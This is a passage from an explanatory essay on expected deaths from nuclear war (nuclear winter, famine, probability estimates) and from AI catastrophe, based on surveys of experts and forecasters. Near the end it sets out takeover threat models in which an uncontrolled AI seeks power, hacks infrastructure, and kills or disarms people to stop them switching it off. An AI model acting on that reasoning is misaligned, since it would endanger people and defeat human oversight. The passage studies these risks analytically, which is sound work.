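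The National Academies report gives no new death toll. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link its four war scenarios to outcomes. Its terms of reference excluded radioactive fallout. It judged that the behaviour of the climate is relatively well understood, but that the fires and the reactions of governments, markets and ordinary people are much less so. Because each step adds uncertainty, it concluded that nobody can yet give precise consequences for any particular war. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

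Committee members were a little more definite at the launch, where they said that only the wars with more warheads were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. For smaller wars, they said, the effect depended on the circumstances. This fits the scientific dispute fairly well, though it is a judgement rather than a calculation.

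### Do the laboratories' interests explain the split?

Most of the sceptics work for laboratories that design nuclear weapons. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a historian's account of the debate, argues that this has shaped their judgement. If a successful first strike would also starve the country that launched it, there is less reason to maintain the ability to launch one, and there may be less reason to fund the weapons and the laboratories. Ross traces this pattern to the 1980s, when Edward Teller of Livermore stressed the uncertainties and Carl Sagan of Cornell University argued that nuclear winter made a first strike self-defeating. He also complains that the laboratories have far more money and computing power than the universities but do not work with them to agree on assumptions.

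This is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it is only weak evidence that the work is wrong. Ross concedes that criticism of the civilian scientists is often reasonable and that neither side has been politically neutral. Many of those scientists think their results weaken the case for a first strike, so they too have a stake in the answer. The Livermore study also fits the charge poorly, because it found that a hundred firestorms with enough fuel would cool the Earth. Anyone who dismissed research because it came from a weapons laboratory would have to reject that result too. The useful objections to the Los Alamos work concern fuel and moisture, and they would apply equally if a university had done it.

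Secrecy is a more practical problem. The National Academies want the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, to coordinate much of the research on war scenarios and urban fuel. Schiff, in the blog series *Nuclear Winter Update*, objects that this would hide the models and target assumptions from outside scientists. His worry is fair, because the soot dispute has depended on such assumptions. The National Academies report does describe possible worldwide disruption of temperature, rainfall and farming, though it doesn't say how likely this is, so Schiff overstates his case when he complains that it never recognises the possibility of a climate catastrophe.

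A more international review is under way. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour; Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against, and the United States abstained. According to Schiff, the panel has 21 members, including four from the United States, two from the United Kingdom and one from China. By early 2026 it had invited outside researchers to contribute evidence. Its report, the first UN study of the subject since 1988, is due by the end of 2027.

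### Whether people could find other food

Even if the soot estimates are right, the famine toll depends on how people respond. Xia and colleagues model countries redirecting animal feed but allow little other adaptation. In a real famine, farmers would presumably stop sowing crops that had failed the year before. They could plant hardier crops or move production towards the tropics, where it would still be warm enough. Coastal countries could grow seaweed, which is promising because the sea would cool less than the land. Factories could turn wood into sugar or grow edible microbes.

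Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled changes of this kind together with continued trade and concluded that the world could prevent many famine deaths, perhaps all of them, even after severe cooling. That contrasts sharply with a toll of 5.3 billion, but preventing those deaths would require rapid changes in what the world produces, cooperation among governments, and food aid for countries that couldn't pay. Much of the research in this area comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to promote such preparations, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the work of the weapons laboratories.

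*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) gives the most detailed numbers for a single country. Richards imagines a scenario worse than any nuclear winter, in which every crop in the United States dies at once, nothing will grow outdoors again, and there is no foreign trade. He asks whether factories could start feeding Americans before the stored food ran out.

American food stocks are lowest in September, just before the main maize and soybean harvests. Richards calculates that September stocks would last 21 to 22 months, and December stocks almost 70, if people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, wasted much less, and stopped using crops for animal feed or fuel. In the 150 Tg famine scenario, nearly all Americans die within nineteen months, after eating all their stored food in the first year. On Richards's figures, careful rationing could keep survivors of the attack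 alive beyond nineteen months even with no harvest. But the United States has unusually large food stocks, and rationing would only postpone the deaths unless new food arrived before the stocks ran out.

Richards favours making food from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already sell these bacteria as animal feed, but they do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements. To supply all the calories Americans need, the factories would use about 16% of the country's annual gas production and 6% of its electricity, and would cost about $530 billion to build. Growing crops indoors under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates. If the disaster came in September, the factories would have to be ready in under two years, with little room for delay. While they were being built, paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants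 could make sugar from wood, which Richards thinks might add about three months of food.

Richards assumes the disaster harms only agriculture, so no cities are bombed and every power station, pipeline and construction firm still works. A war between the United States and Russia would destroy much of the industry the plan needs. His calculation may therefore be a better guide to what an undamaged industrial country could do. Few other countries have America's combination of gas, factories and stored grain.

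Cooperation is just as doubtful. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own people, even though the world was not running out of food. After a nuclear war, there would be a real shortage, and governments would be much more tempted to restrict exports. After the largest war, even open trade would help only if countries had first found ways to produce a great deal of new food.

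Billions of people who would die under the standard calculation might therefore survive a nuclear winter. It would be unwise to count on this, because many of the proposed foods exist only on a small scale, and researchers have not yet run field trials of crops in the dim, cold conditions expected after a nuclear war.

### Deaths the famine models leave out

The models also leave out things that would raise the toll. Xia and colleagues calculate how colder, darker weather affects crops, but assume that farmers still have fertiliser, pesticides and diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimate that losing agricultural supplies such as fertiliser and pesticides could cut production by up to 70% in some places, partly in addition to the losses from the weather. Even a modest further loss can have a large effect on a country that is only just feeding itself. A hypothetical country with 2,000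 kilocalories per person a day after the cooling, slightly above the survival ration of 1,911, could keep everyone alive. If a lack of fertiliser then cut its food supply by 20%, to 1,600 kilocalories, 16% of its people would starve.

Power cuts would spoil refrigerated food and stop mills and pumps, and a country without fuel might be unable to deliver the grain it had. Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues (2026) found that the ground would freeze deep enough to disrupt drinking water supplies across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The National Academies also mention untreated injuries, the spread of disease, and large numbers of displaced people needing shelter. Hungry people die more easily of infections, so these causes would add to one another, but nobody has a credible worldwide total for them. The famine figures also exclude deaths from fallout.

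These omissions matter most for small and medium-sized wars. In the 150 Tg soot scenario, four-fifths of humanity starves, so other causes can add at most the remaining fifth. After a war that produces little soot, those other causes could account for most of the deaths outside the bombed cities.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The next table uses these assumptions to give three estimates for each kind of war. Each estimate applies the famine model's death rates to today's 8.2 billion people, and adds direct deaths where there is little overlap between the people killed directly and those who starve. The middle estimates are not averages, and nobody has established how likely each case is.

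The low estimate for the regional war counts only people killed by the explosions. It would be nearly the same if the full 5 Tg of soot rose but trade continued. Hess cites a forecast that India and Pakistan would have 400 to 500 warheads between them by 2025, so the high estimate uses about half that number, 250. A war with 500 warheads would kill more than 3 billion people on the same assumptions.

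The low estimate for the United States and Russia multiplies 2,000 warheads by about 80,000 direct deaths each, the average in the largest famine scenario. The toll would be lower if some warheads were aimed away from cities, and higher if the most crowded cities were targeted first. The middle estimate assumes that half the warheads hit cities and that 27 Tg of soot reaches the stratosphere, less than the 34 Tg calculated above by simple proportion. This reduction allows for some of the doubts about fires, but not for the very low soot figures from Los Alamos. Both low estimates leave out deaths from fallout and the collapse of services, so they are probably too low even if the sceptics are right about soot.

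| War | Estimate | Main assumptions | Deaths | Share of the present generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Low | 100 warheads of 15 kilotons; no lasting cooling; trade continues | 30 million | 0.4% |
| India and Pakistan | Middle | 100 warheads of 15 kilotons; 5 Tg of soot; food exports stop; little adaptation | 340 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan | High | 250 warheads of 100 kilotons; 37 Tg; food exports stop; little adaptation | 2.7 billion | 33% |
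| United States and Russia | Low | 2,000 warheads; no lasting cooling, or new foods and trade prevent famine | 160 million | 2% |
| United States and Russia | Middle | 2,000 warheads, half on cities; 27 Tg; food exports stop; little adaptation | 1.9 billion | 23% |
| United States and Russia | High | 4,400 warheads on cities; 150 Tg; food exports stop; little adaptation | 6.5 billion | 80% |

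## How likely is a nuclear war in a given year?

Expected deaths depend on the probability of each kind of war as well as its death toll. Researchers have estimated these probabilities from the historical record, from models of how a crisis or false alarm could lead to a launch, and by asking experts. Most estimates for any use of a nuclear weapon in war fall between 0.1% and 2% a year. For a war that kills at least 10 million people, forecasts from the largest survey of nuclear experts imply about 0.24% a year, and those from a panel of superforecasters imply about 0.05%. A US–Russian exchange large enough to cause severe nuclear winter must be less likely than that, but nobody has good evidence on how much less.

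### The record since 1945

By August 2026, 81 years had passed without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. Dividing the number of uses by the number of years gives zero, which is plainly too low. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, avoids this. If an event has happened in s of the past n years, the rule puts its chance of happening next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

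With s = 0 and n = 81, the chance is 1/83, or 1.2%.

The rule's derivation starts from the assumption that the annual probability p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of 81 years in a row without nuclear use is (1 − p)⁸¹, which falls rapidly as p rises. The average of all values of p, weighted by that chance, is 1/83.

The starting assumption is hard to defend, because it amounts to expecting a nuclear attack every other year before seeing any evidence. Another common starting assumption gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.6%. Under the first assumption, counting 1945 as a year with an attack, instead of starting the count after Nagasaki, gives 2/84, or 2.4%.

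The rule is little help in estimating the chance of a full exchange, because it gives the same 1.2% for a war that kills 10 million people and for one that kills everybody, since neither has happened in those 81 years. A full exchange must be less likely than any use at all, because someone could use one or two weapons and then stop. At best, 1.2% is a rough guide to the chance of any use.

We can't infer much from the record, even about the yearly risk of any nuclear use. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been only 1.6%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The chance would have been 44% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, although expected deaths differ tenfold between them.

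Near misses also provide evidence about the yearly risk of nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. A coin that wobbles on its edge before landing on tails is more worrying than one that falls flat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

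Hellman's other comparison is with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tyres had failed far more often than those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began the same way. A burst tyre ruptured a tank, and then the leaking fuel caught fire.

Bennett notes that public lists of near misses are biased and incomplete because governments keep many records secret. Near misses can suggest that the risk is high, but every crisis that ended without a launch is also some evidence that the last safeguards work. To weigh these two interpretations, we need an estimate of how often a crisis or alarm would get past each safeguard.

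### Multiplying the steps to a launch

In 2008, Hellman could find no study that estimated how often nuclear deterrence would fail. His later chapter puts the risk "on the order of 1 percent per year". At that rate, a child born today would have a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war in an expected lifetime of 85 years.

A simple calculation gives a figure similar to Hellman's 1%. If a crisis like the one over Cuba happens once in 50 years, and Kennedy's odds of a third to a half are right, the annual risk is 2% times those odds, or 0.7% to 1%. But Kennedy was speaking of war, which might have stayed conventional, and his odds were an impression. Hellman also uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, while acknowledging that a nuclear war could stay limited, so his 1% is not a reliable estimate for full-scale nuclear war.

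*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more detailed model of one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in what its leaders believe is retaliation. The model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen for the disaster to occur, and adds the rates of separate routes that could each cause it.

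When one type of sensor in the American warning system, such as a satellite, raises an alarm, its operators check the alarm. If a second type, such as radar, seems to confirm it, officers hold a conference to assess the threat. If they are highly confident in the warning, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before any missiles arrive. The model assumes that Russia's system works in much the same way.

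| Input | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Single-sensor alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year |
| Alarms that a second sensor seems to confirm, per country | None a year (4/7 chance) or two a year (3/7 chance) |
| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |

A simplified calculation for calm periods shows how the model works. Suppose each of the two countries has two confirmed alarms a year, or 74 over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If officers dismissed all 74, Laplace's rule gives a 1/76 chance that the next one reaches the country's leader.

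Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider launching. In 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American missile, and its leaders decided not to launch. Applied to this single case, Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of a launch next time. The annual rate is

4 × 1/76 × 1/3 = 1.8%

The model assigns a 3/7 probability to an alarm rate this high and a 4/7 probability to no confirmed alarms, so the average is about 0.75%. Running the full model with 10,000 randomly drawn sets of inputs gives about 1% for calm periods.

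Crises add about as much risk again, although with the average inputs the two countries would be in crisis only 0.16% of the time. Each side is more likely to believe a warning during a crisis, and a single-sensor alarm that operators can't resolve in time may be enough to bring the decision to a leader. At the average alarm rate, the two countries would have about 17 single-sensor alarms between them in a three-week crisis. Leaders might have up to half an hour to decide if the warning was of missiles launched from the other country, but almost no time if it was of missiles from a nearby submarine.

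Barrett and colleagues estimate a mean overall risk of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If they assume leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The high end of the range, 7% a year, is hard to reconcile with the absence of any such launch since 1975. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 2.5%. At the mean of 2%, it would have been 36%, so the mean is still plausible. The alarm counts are also old. They come from American records for 1977 to 1983, and the United States stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, but that the model may still understate the overall risk because it leaves out many other ways the system could fail.

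The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. The figure of 1/3 comes from applying Laplace's rule to one harmless case, and it is based on almost no evidence about how presidents behave. If the true chance were 1 in 30, the calm-period estimate in the simplified calculation would fall from 0.75% to under 0.1%. The fault tree helps show where a mistake could happen and which safeguards matter, but its final percentage depends heavily on this input.

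### What experts and forecasters expect

The third approach is to ask people who study the subject. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters between March and May 2024. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They also asked 401 members of the US public. The next table lists these answers with those from earlier surveys, each converted to an annual probability by assuming the risk is the same every year.

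| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1997 | 23 non-experts | Same | 30% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War (about 80 million deaths) | 5% over 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.2% or 0.45% |
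| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the US public | Same | 10% | 0.5% |

The 2015 survey has two entries because Williams and colleagues report its result in both forms, and the two don't agree.

The 2005 figure is high partly because it includes terrorism. According to Barrett and colleagues, 79% of respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists. If a fifth of the risk came from governments, the chance of a government using a nuclear weapon would be about 0.5% a year, close to the 1997 figure. Barrett and colleagues also suspect that the survey's design pushed the answers up. No nuclear attack occurred in the following ten years, but that doesn't prove a single forecast of 20% wrong.

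Experts in the 2024 survey disagreed widely. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 1% to 18.5% over the whole forecast period, or from 0.05% to almost 1% a year. The middle half of superforecasters' forecasts ran from 0.15% to 2.3% over the whole period. Those who gave higher forecasts cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons, new military technology and weakening arms control. Those who gave lower forecasts cited the long time since nuclear weapons were last used, the deterrent effect of retaliation, and the many strikes on cities needed to kill 10 million people.

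The expected-deaths calculation needs the mean of the experts' estimates. A quarter of the experts gave at least 18.5%, another quarter at least 5%, and another at least 1%, so the mean is at least 6%. It is probably a good deal higher, because some answers were far above the minimum for their quarter.

It is hard to say which group to trust. The superforecasters built their track record mostly on questions that resolve within about six months. The experts know the subject better, but may have chosen it because it worried them. They came mainly from universities and think tanks, and very few were from eastern Europe or East Asia.

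Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the experts' median forecast. Among the third of experts whose guesses were least accurate, the median forecast of a catastrophe was 25%, compared with 2% among the third whose guesses were most accurate. Experts who see a high risk may expect other experts to see it too, so their poor guesses don't show that their forecasts are wrong.

Participants thought Russia and NATO were the most likely source of a nuclear catastrophe, but no pair of adversaries dominated. The next table shows the probability experts gave each pair of being the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Respondents chose one pair based on their expertise, so for each pair the table separates those who chose it from everyone else. The survey also included Israel and Iran.

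| Adversaries | Median share, experts who chose this pair | Median share, other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |

Experts on a region tended to see more danger there, though the difference was statistically significant only for Korea. How the risk is spread across regions affects expected deaths because these wars would differ greatly in scale. North Korea and India have far fewer warheads than Russia, and a war that just passes 10 million deaths may put little soot into the stratosphere.

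### Events that would change the estimate

Respondents to the 2024 survey also estimated how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts for 2045. The figures below are median multipliers. A multiplier of 3 means that a respondent would triple their estimated probability of a catastrophe if they learned that the event was going to happen.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
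|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
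| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

These answers date from the spring of 2024, but the multipliers can be used to adjust them roughly for what has happened since. If Russian and American forces began fighting, the median expert's 5% would rise to about 15%. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2026. The median estimate among 25 experts was that a US–Russian treaty to replace it would cut the risk by 20%, from 5% to 4%. That change is much smaller than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

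Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how far an event can move individual estimates. In February 2022, 34% of American adults in one poll thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely, and in a February 2024 poll 67% did. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that American intelligence agencies in the autumn of 2022 saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson.

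Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, likened the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1.2% to 17% a year. Even at 17%, there is a 58% chance of three years without nuclear war, so three such years would be only weak evidence against his estimate. But the experts surveyed in the war's third year gave a median chance of 1% for a deliberate nuclear detonation anywhere before 2030. Hellman's wartime figure therefore looks more like a warning than a forecast many specialists would share.

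### From one weapon to a full exchange

A war that begins with one nuclear weapon might end there. Carnegie Endowment tried to measure the chance of further escalation in three workshops in 2024, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, regional experts and skilled forecasters. They considered four imagined crises for each pair of countries, all set in 2029 and each beginning with 25 deaths. For each crisis, they estimated the chance of moving up a ladder:

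- 100 more deaths;
- an adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert;
- the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region;
- the United States uses one;
- the adversary strikes a US state with one.

Participants' answers differed by many orders of magnitude. In one of the China crises, the highest estimate for a strike on a US state was about 10²⁰ times the lowest. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps turns moderate disagreements about each step into a very large one about the result. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance produces 1 in 100,000, while giving each a 1% chance produces 1 in 10 billion. Specialists were no more or less pessimistic than forecasters.

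Respondents agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear use. In about two-thirds of the answers, the war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach a US state. If those answers are right, fewer than a third of the nuclear wars in these crises would involve a strike on a US state. The Carnegie Endowment counts a detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use even if it is only a test or a demonstration, which makes stopping early more plausible. A strike on a US state could be as small as a single explosion.

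The following table uses the 2024 survey to estimate how the annual probability falls as the war gets larger. The top row adds the median chances of a deliberate and an inadvertent detonation before 2030. The third row is a fifth to a quarter of the risk in the second. That share comes from the experts' answers about Russia and NATO, and is applied to the superforecasters as well. The last row is based on the assumption, which no survey supports, that half of those wars would be at least as large as the middle US–Russian case in the previous section, which produces 27 Tg of soot.

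| Event | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any deliberate or inadvertent use | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| More than 10 million deaths, mainly caused by Russia and NATO | 0.05–0.06% | 0.01% |
| US–Russian exchange large enough for severe nuclear winter | about 0.03% | about 0.005% |

The probability falls by a factor of about 15 to 20 from the first row to the last. The last row would nearly double if a war between Russia and NATO were almost certain to escalate to a full exchange once it had killed 10 million people, and would fall to a fifth of its value if the chance of that escalation were one in ten.

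In the table, the chance of any nuclear attack is suspiciously close to the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people. The two figures imply that more than half of the attacks experts expect would kill that many. Yet when the survey asked experts to suppose a deliberate detonation before 2030, the median expert raised the chance of a catastrophe only to about 20%. If a fifth of attacks become catastrophes, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.24% a year, the chance of an attack must be 1.2% a year, three times the figure in the table. Perhaps respondents expect the 2030s to be more dangerous than the years before, and medians from different questions need not be consistent. But either the chance of any attack is too low or the chance of a catastrophe is too high, and we can't tell which from the survey.

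Comparing two sets of expert forecasts gives an independent reason to treat the table as approximate. The XPT's nuclear experts put the annual chance of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.12%, half the 2024 experts' figure for 10 million deaths. Since the first threshold is about 80 times as high, a probability only half as large suggests that forecasters either expect large nuclear wars to be very large or don't distinguish much between big numbers.

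The fault tree conflicts with the survey far more sharply. Its median of 0.9% a year for an inadvertent US or Russian launch is about four times the surveyed experts' rate for an inadvertent detonation by any country, and about 50 times the superforecasters'. The survey seems the better starting point because the model's estimate depends on the unsupported one-in-three chance that a leader would launch. Ignoring the model would still be a mistake, because giving its 2% mean a weight of only 10%, and assuming that a mistaken launch would lead to a full exchange, would raise the experts' 0.03% to about 0.2% a year.

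## How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills people alive today?

Forecasters of nuclear war can start from eighty years of history. AI has never killed people on the scale of a nuclear war, so estimates of its risk come almost entirely from arguments and surveys, and most of the surveys are about something other than deaths. In a 2026 survey about deaths, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%. Many better-known estimates are between 10% and 50%, but some of them include outcomes that most people might survive, and others come from people who work on AI safety because the danger worries them.

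### How AI could kill on this scale

An AI catastrophe could begin with people misusing AI. A group that wanted to start a pandemic could use AI to design the pathogen, or a government could give AI systems control of weapons and lose control of a conflict. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article lists engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation among the routes that forecasters mentioned in 2026. One of the less worried forecasters thought human decisions would probably be behind any death toll this large, even if AI played a supporting role.

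A catastrophe could also begin with a system that its makers can't control and that seeks power to achieve its goals, without wanting to harm people. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes researchers' fears that such a system could hack computers, build biological weapons or seize critical infrastructure.

Misuse would probably kill only part of humanity. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people by a common estimate, less than 3% of the world's population. An engineered disease could be far worse, but to kill everyone it would have to reach isolated communities. By the highest of the earlier estimates, a nuclear war started by AI could kill up to about 80% of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily lead to extinction, because people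 live in many scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Something else would have to kill the survivors. A hostile AI still operating after the collapse might do so, which is the main reason to associate extinction more with loss of control than with misuse.

Forecasters expect most AI disasters to kill far less than a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, some of which might kill nobody. The median expert gave only a 2% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Neither question separately covers disasters between these two sizes, such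 as a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

### Why a published "risk from AI" is not a death probability

In September 2026, other researchers publicly supported a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes one of them, Paul Christiano, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but people could permanently lose control of the world to AI systems and survive.

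The most widely cited surveys of AI researchers use a single question to cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects AI to rule over a living population can give the same answer as one who expects it to kill everyone. To get expected deaths from such an answer, we need to know how many people a takeover would kill.

There are serious arguments that an AI that took control would kill nearly everyone. People who were still free could try to switch it off or build a rival, so an AI protecting its goals would have a reason to kill them. It might also kill people without meaning to. An AI that expanded its industry with no concern for human life could take over farmland and water or make the climate unlivable. Some worried forecasters compare this with the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals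 on most continents, even though people usually just wanted food or land.

However, an AI could take over by disarming and watching people rather than killing them, and at first it would probably need human workers to keep power stations and chip factories running. Once it no longer needed them, it could keep them alive with a tiny share of its resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough for it to do so. But a system with no concern for them would have no reason to use even that much. Killing everyone might also be difficult, for the same reasons that it is hard for any disaster to cause extinction.

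These arguments lower the estimated chance of extinction more than the estimated chance of mass death. A violent takeover could kill billions of people before the AI was secure enough to spare the rest. The number of deaths among people alive today depends much more on whether a takeover would be violent than on whether a few people would survive it.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. If this outcome occurs, they think there is a 40% chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people, a 30% chance that it kills 3 billion, and a 30% chance that it takes power without killing anyone. The conditional death toll is then

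0.4 × 8.2 billion + 0.3 × 3 billion + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 billion

The expected toll is about 420 million deaths, roughly half of the 820 million we would get by treating the whole 10% as extinction. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The total also leaves out AI disasters that kill many people but don't permanently damage humanity's future. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people might fall outside the original 10%.

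### What the estimates refer to

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with harmful aims at about one in ten over the next hundred years. Later estimates come mainly from AI Impacts, which has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and from the Forecasting Research Institute. Staff at AI companies have also given personal estimates, including Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions. The next table gives individual estimates for Ord and Hubinger and medians for the rest.

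| Date | Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | About 100 years | 10% |
| Spring 2023 | 11 sceptical forecasters | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Spring 2023 | 11 concerned experts | Same | By 2100 | 20% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | 5% |
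| December 2024 | AI researchers, next AI Impacts survey | Same | No end date | 10% |
| May and June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| May and June 2026 | Superforecasters | Same | By 2100 | 2.4% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Ten years | Over 10% |

The two 5% entries in this table are estimates of different things. The researchers in 2023 estimated the chance of a permanent loss of power or life at any time in the future, while the experts in 2026 estimated the chance of a certain death toll by 2100.

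### Surveys of AI researchers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey, more than three times the median of 5%. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift among respondents can move the median from 5% to 10%. The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion.

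In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of researchers' answers in the 2024 survey ranged from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The range does show that the median of 10% isn't a consensus, but most of those answers are still high for an outcome this bad.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less at those venues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey argue that AI Impacts' framing of the question encourages alarming answers. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to criticisms of its methods and attributes some of the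 doubts to misunderstandings. Even with a perfect sample, the question would not separate deaths from disempowerment.

More researchers in the survey were concerned about misuse than about loss of control. About 70% had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses in the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can consider a 5% risk serious and still worry more about harms that AI is already causing.

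The estimates that made headlines in 2026 came from a much narrower group. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by Smartmania, covers interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The organisers acknowledge that the group is unrepresentative. They found people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

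These insiders may know things about the newest systems that outsiders don't, so their views deserve some weight. But selection can greatly change the average. People at a public Harvard University event about existential risk from AI answered a version of the 2023 question before the event, and their mean was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

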